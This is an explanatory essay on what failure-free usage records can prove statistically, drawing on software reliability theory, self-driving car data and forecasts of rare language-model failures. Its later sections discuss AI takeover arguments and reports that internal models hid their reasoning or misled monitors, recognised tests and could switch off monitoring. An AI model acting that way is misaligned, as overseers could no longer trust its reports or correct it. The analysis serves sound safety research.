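A record of n trouble-free uses can rule out failure rates above about 3 in n, so the number needed depends on how rare failures have to be. A few thousand uses may be enough for a program that suggests films, but no practical number would be enough for one whose failure could be a disaster. The record loses its value as evidence if the system, its users or its opportunities to do harm change in ways that matter.

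### The rule of three

Suppose every conversation with a chatbot has the same small chance, p, of a serious failure, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance of no failures in n conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000, a clean record over a million conversations is almost impossible. If p is 1 in a million, it happens about 37% of the time, so a clean record cannot rule that rate out.

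The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After a million conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from this record. At 3 failures per million, a service that handles a billion conversations would have 3,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude jokes, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent may be too many. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion would take 3 billion conversations without a failure.

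These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If the company's checks catch only a tenth of them, the rate of noticed failures is p/10. A clean record then shows only that p/10 is below 3/n, so the bound on p is 30/n. A million conversations with no noticed failures would be compatible with 30 failures per million, or 30,000 in a billion. The company often doesn't know what fraction of failures its checks catch, so it may not know how much to weaken the bound.

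A single failure in n uses raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a company fixes the fault and restarts the count after every failure, its record will always show zero failures, however many have occurred.

### Even odds of another equal period

The rule of three limits the failure rate, but people often want to know how long their luck will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for someone who has no opinion about a program's reliability before it runs. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

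R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 100 hours is 91%, another 1,000 hours 50%, and another 9,000 hours 10%. By the same calculation, a system that had handled one million conversations without a failure would have an even chance of getting through the next million and about one chance in 1,000 of getting through the next billion.

The formula comes from treating every failure rate as equally likely at the start, then giving more weight to the rates that best explain the clean record. The same starting assumption leads to the rule of three. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that these differences could not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what some industries require.

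The standard for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Someone with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years of continuous running, to have even odds that it would run another billion without failure.

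In practice, engineers know how the program works and who built it, and this can justify more confidence than testing alone. But when the test is short, most of the confidence has to come from that prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000. This observer must already be almost that confident before the test begins.

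A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

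Fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, testers had found 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, testers had run the program almost 12 times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so those that remain cause them rarely. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

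A repair can also introduce a new fault. To be confident that a repaired program is at least as reliable as it was before, its developers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

### The 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because people agree on what a crash is and can count the miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher is:

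n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that many miles.

A record with no deaths is the most favourable case, and even a very safe fleet will probably be involved in a fatal crash eventually. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. It would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a 20% lower fatality rate than human drivers are safer.

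Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. At a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the simplest comparison. The human rate also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long trial might not match them at the end.

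In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report did not mention earlier aerospace work, including Littlewood and Strigini's. Ladkin was replying to Phil Koopman, who had called the report dated because researchers had since found many other reasons why a mileage total might not show that a car is acceptably safe.

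### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has the kind of record that was still hypothetical when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares how many crashes it had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate.

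| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference in serious crashes. Waymo had only three, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that count is about nine, still far below 58.

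The human baseline comes from police reports of crashes on the kinds of road Waymo used, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these results do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. In a separate study of insurance claims, Waymo cars had 90% fewer injury claims than fairly new cars driven by people, a harder baseline to beat.

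The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. These were crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure.

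The benefit varied by city. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also had to decide which crashes to count, because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that most people would ignore. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met their standard for inclusion. A similar study is not possible for other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, they have to report crashes but not miles driven.

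None of this yet supports a claim about deaths. Waymo does not compare fatality rates because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without a death. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. This death would count, because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Even if it were the only one, the upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.09. The national rate is also a poor baseline for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

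Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software. The company says that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers often combine versions when they study other safety equipment. But a bad new release could go unnoticed in the total. Human drivers would have about one serious crash in 5 million miles on these streets, so a release as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 35% chance of covering that distance without one. Waymo therefore relies on separate tests and a written safety argument to approve each release.

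The record also covers only the roads where the cars have driven. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handled construction sites, even though federal data showed no Waymo crashes at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

AI developers want to find rare failures before they release a model, without waiting for a billion conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by measuring near misses. An ordinary test records whether a model refused a dangerous request. But a model's answers vary, so a request it refuses in the test might still succeed one time in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability.

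They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| Number of different requests | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 |

In powers of ten, the chances are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, so the exponent halves each time the number of requests rises tenfold. A developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no failure. But the developer could find the pattern by measuring each request's probability of causing a failure, and could then predict that 100,000 requests would include one that causes a failure about a third of the time.

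Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

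Forecasts that are accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but with that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which took little compute but missed other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that used complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

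The method assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Suppose a request appears in one of every 100,000 conversations and succeeds a third of the time, causing about 3 failures per million conversations. If someone posts that request on a forum and users copy it in 1% of conversations, there will be about 3,300 failures per million, even though neither the model nor the request has changed.

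The straight line also has to continue beyond the range anyone has checked. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect it to hold, but checking would require millions or billions of requests. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the measured probabilities will also be too low.

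A forecast does not show developers what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour from a given model. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than sampling the model's answers until researchers have some real examples, then training a copy of the model on them. For behaviour that occurs once in a billion answers, collecting one example this way would take about a billion attempts.

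### What the figures assume

All these calculations depend on the assumptions that conditions are stable, trials are independent, failures are detectable, and the system behaves the same way when the stakes or its opportunities change.

Conditions are stable if the system stays the same and there is no distribution shift, such as a first snowstorm for Waymo's cars.

Trials are independent if one failure does not make others more likely. Suppose a million conversations come from 1,000 companies, each using its own standard prompt in 1,000 conversations, so that the model fails in either all of a company's conversations or none of them. The record then contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. Robotaxis can have the same problem, since they share software and a citywide power cut could confuse all of them at once.

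Crashes are easier to detect than bad advice. An airbag either deploys or does not, while a subtle error in a legal document may not matter until years later. Some failures may never come to light, and no number of apparently clean uses can establish an upper limit on how often those happen.

The assumption about conduct can fail even when the others hold. A cashier who has handled small sums honestly for ten years has given little evidence about what they would do with a million dollars and no audit. For an AI agent, the strength of the evidence depends on how many chances it had to do the harmful thing. If only 200 of a million tasks gave it a chance to switch off its monitoring, and it never did, the upper bound on how often it would do so is about 3 in 200, or 1.5% per opportunity. If none of the tasks gave it a chance, the record provides no upper bound.

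A model update and a large gain in capability affect the assumptions differently:

| Assumption | After an ordinary update | After a large gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | Doubtful, because the same request may get a different answer | Fails, because people also give the model new tasks and tools |
| Independent trials | Little change, since all users already shared one model | Weaker if many copies of the model work together |
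| Detectable failures | Usually holds if the old checks still work | Doubtful, because people may not understand the model's errors or may believe its deceptions |
| Conduct does not depend on stakes or opportunities | No better tested than before | Largely untested, because the model may have options that no earlier model had |

A record of trouble-free use can still be evidence after some updates. If developers changed only how a chatbot formats tables, the record is probably still relevant to how it handles requests for weapons. But that is a judgement about the update, and developers can't confirm it from conversations that took place before the change.

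Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating the probability that an assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. If developers think there is a 1% chance that the old record does not apply to the new model, they cannot then claim that the risk of failure is below 1%, even if the record contains a trillion conversations. Beyond a certain point, checking the assumption reduces uncertainty more than adding more trouble-free use does.

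### Is there a second try?

Developers learn something from most failures. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days and added tests for the fault. Developers can learn this way only if people survive the failure and can still correct the system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not learn from the most serious failure and try again. In his view, a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so a method for controlling it has to work the first time anyone runs a system that dangerous. Researchers can practise only on weaker systems, but an AI with no chance of overpowering its developers has no reason to try, so some problems may first appear when an AI could succeed. Yudkowsky thought people could probably solve the problem if they had decades and unlimited attempts,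 as in ordinary science.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers might get only one attempt at the critical moment, but disagreed that they could learn little beforehand. Researchers can build small examples of the feared failures, see which remedies work, and test whether they understand what a model is doing. He conceded that nothing would force developers to solve the problem before going further, or show them clearly which examples resembled the real danger. He thought this was a much greater difficulty for institutions than for the science.

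The rule of three supports Yudkowsky on a narrow point. If no system has ever had a real opportunity to take control, the number of relevant trials is zero, and the good behaviour of weaker systems sets no statistical limit on the risk. Researchers may still learn from weaker systems, just as engineers can learn why a bridge design fails by testing a model in a wind tunnel, as long as they understand which forces change with size. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers will understand AI well enough to know which lessons still apply to stronger systems.

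Evidence from current models gives some support to both views. While models were still weak enough to study safely, researchers discovered that the models recognise tests and found a partial remedy, as Christiano would expect. But the better models become at recognising tests, the less we can infer from their good behaviour, which is closer to Yudkowsky's concern.

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, or releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from each, depends on the steps between systems being small. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, which was a reason to treat even weak systems with great caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a continuous series, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It said gradual release would also give society time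 to adapt.

This argument is good if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, because most of the old evidence still applies. It is much weaker if capability jumps, or if companies use their strongest models for months before the public sees them. Both now seem to be happening. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other internal work, which the safety record of its public models does not cover.

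*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Recent advances had shocked researchers, and the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

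Mills's sources were anonymous, and the report does not show what share of the staff agreed with them. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources knew about models outsiders cannot test, and their account challenges the idea that each system is a small step from the last.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that meant a sacrifice. OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Internal use can therefore harm outsiders while leaving them with little evidence about the system responsible.

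OpenAI had already moved away from simply releasing models and learning from their use. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned a broad release but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. This reduces the harm a failure can do while OpenAI learns. But months of trouble-free use by trusted testers would be little evidence of what happens when anyone, including criminals, can use those abilities.

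### Making failures recoverable

If nobody can show in advance that a system is reliable enough, another option is to require less reliability from it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate protection.

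Combining safeguards helps less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. If two filters each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. But if half of the attacks that get past one also get past the other, both will miss one in 200. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programs written by different teams did not fail independently, partly because difficult inputs were difficult for all of them. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may well have the same problem.

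Limiting what an AI system can reach also helps developers keep the chance to try again after a failure. A coding agent that works on a copy of a database can delete everything in it without lasting damage, and the developers can learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky objects that a sufficiently capable system would find a way around such limits. Developers could not answer him by pointing to a long record of weaker agents staying within the limits, because those agents may never have been able to get out.
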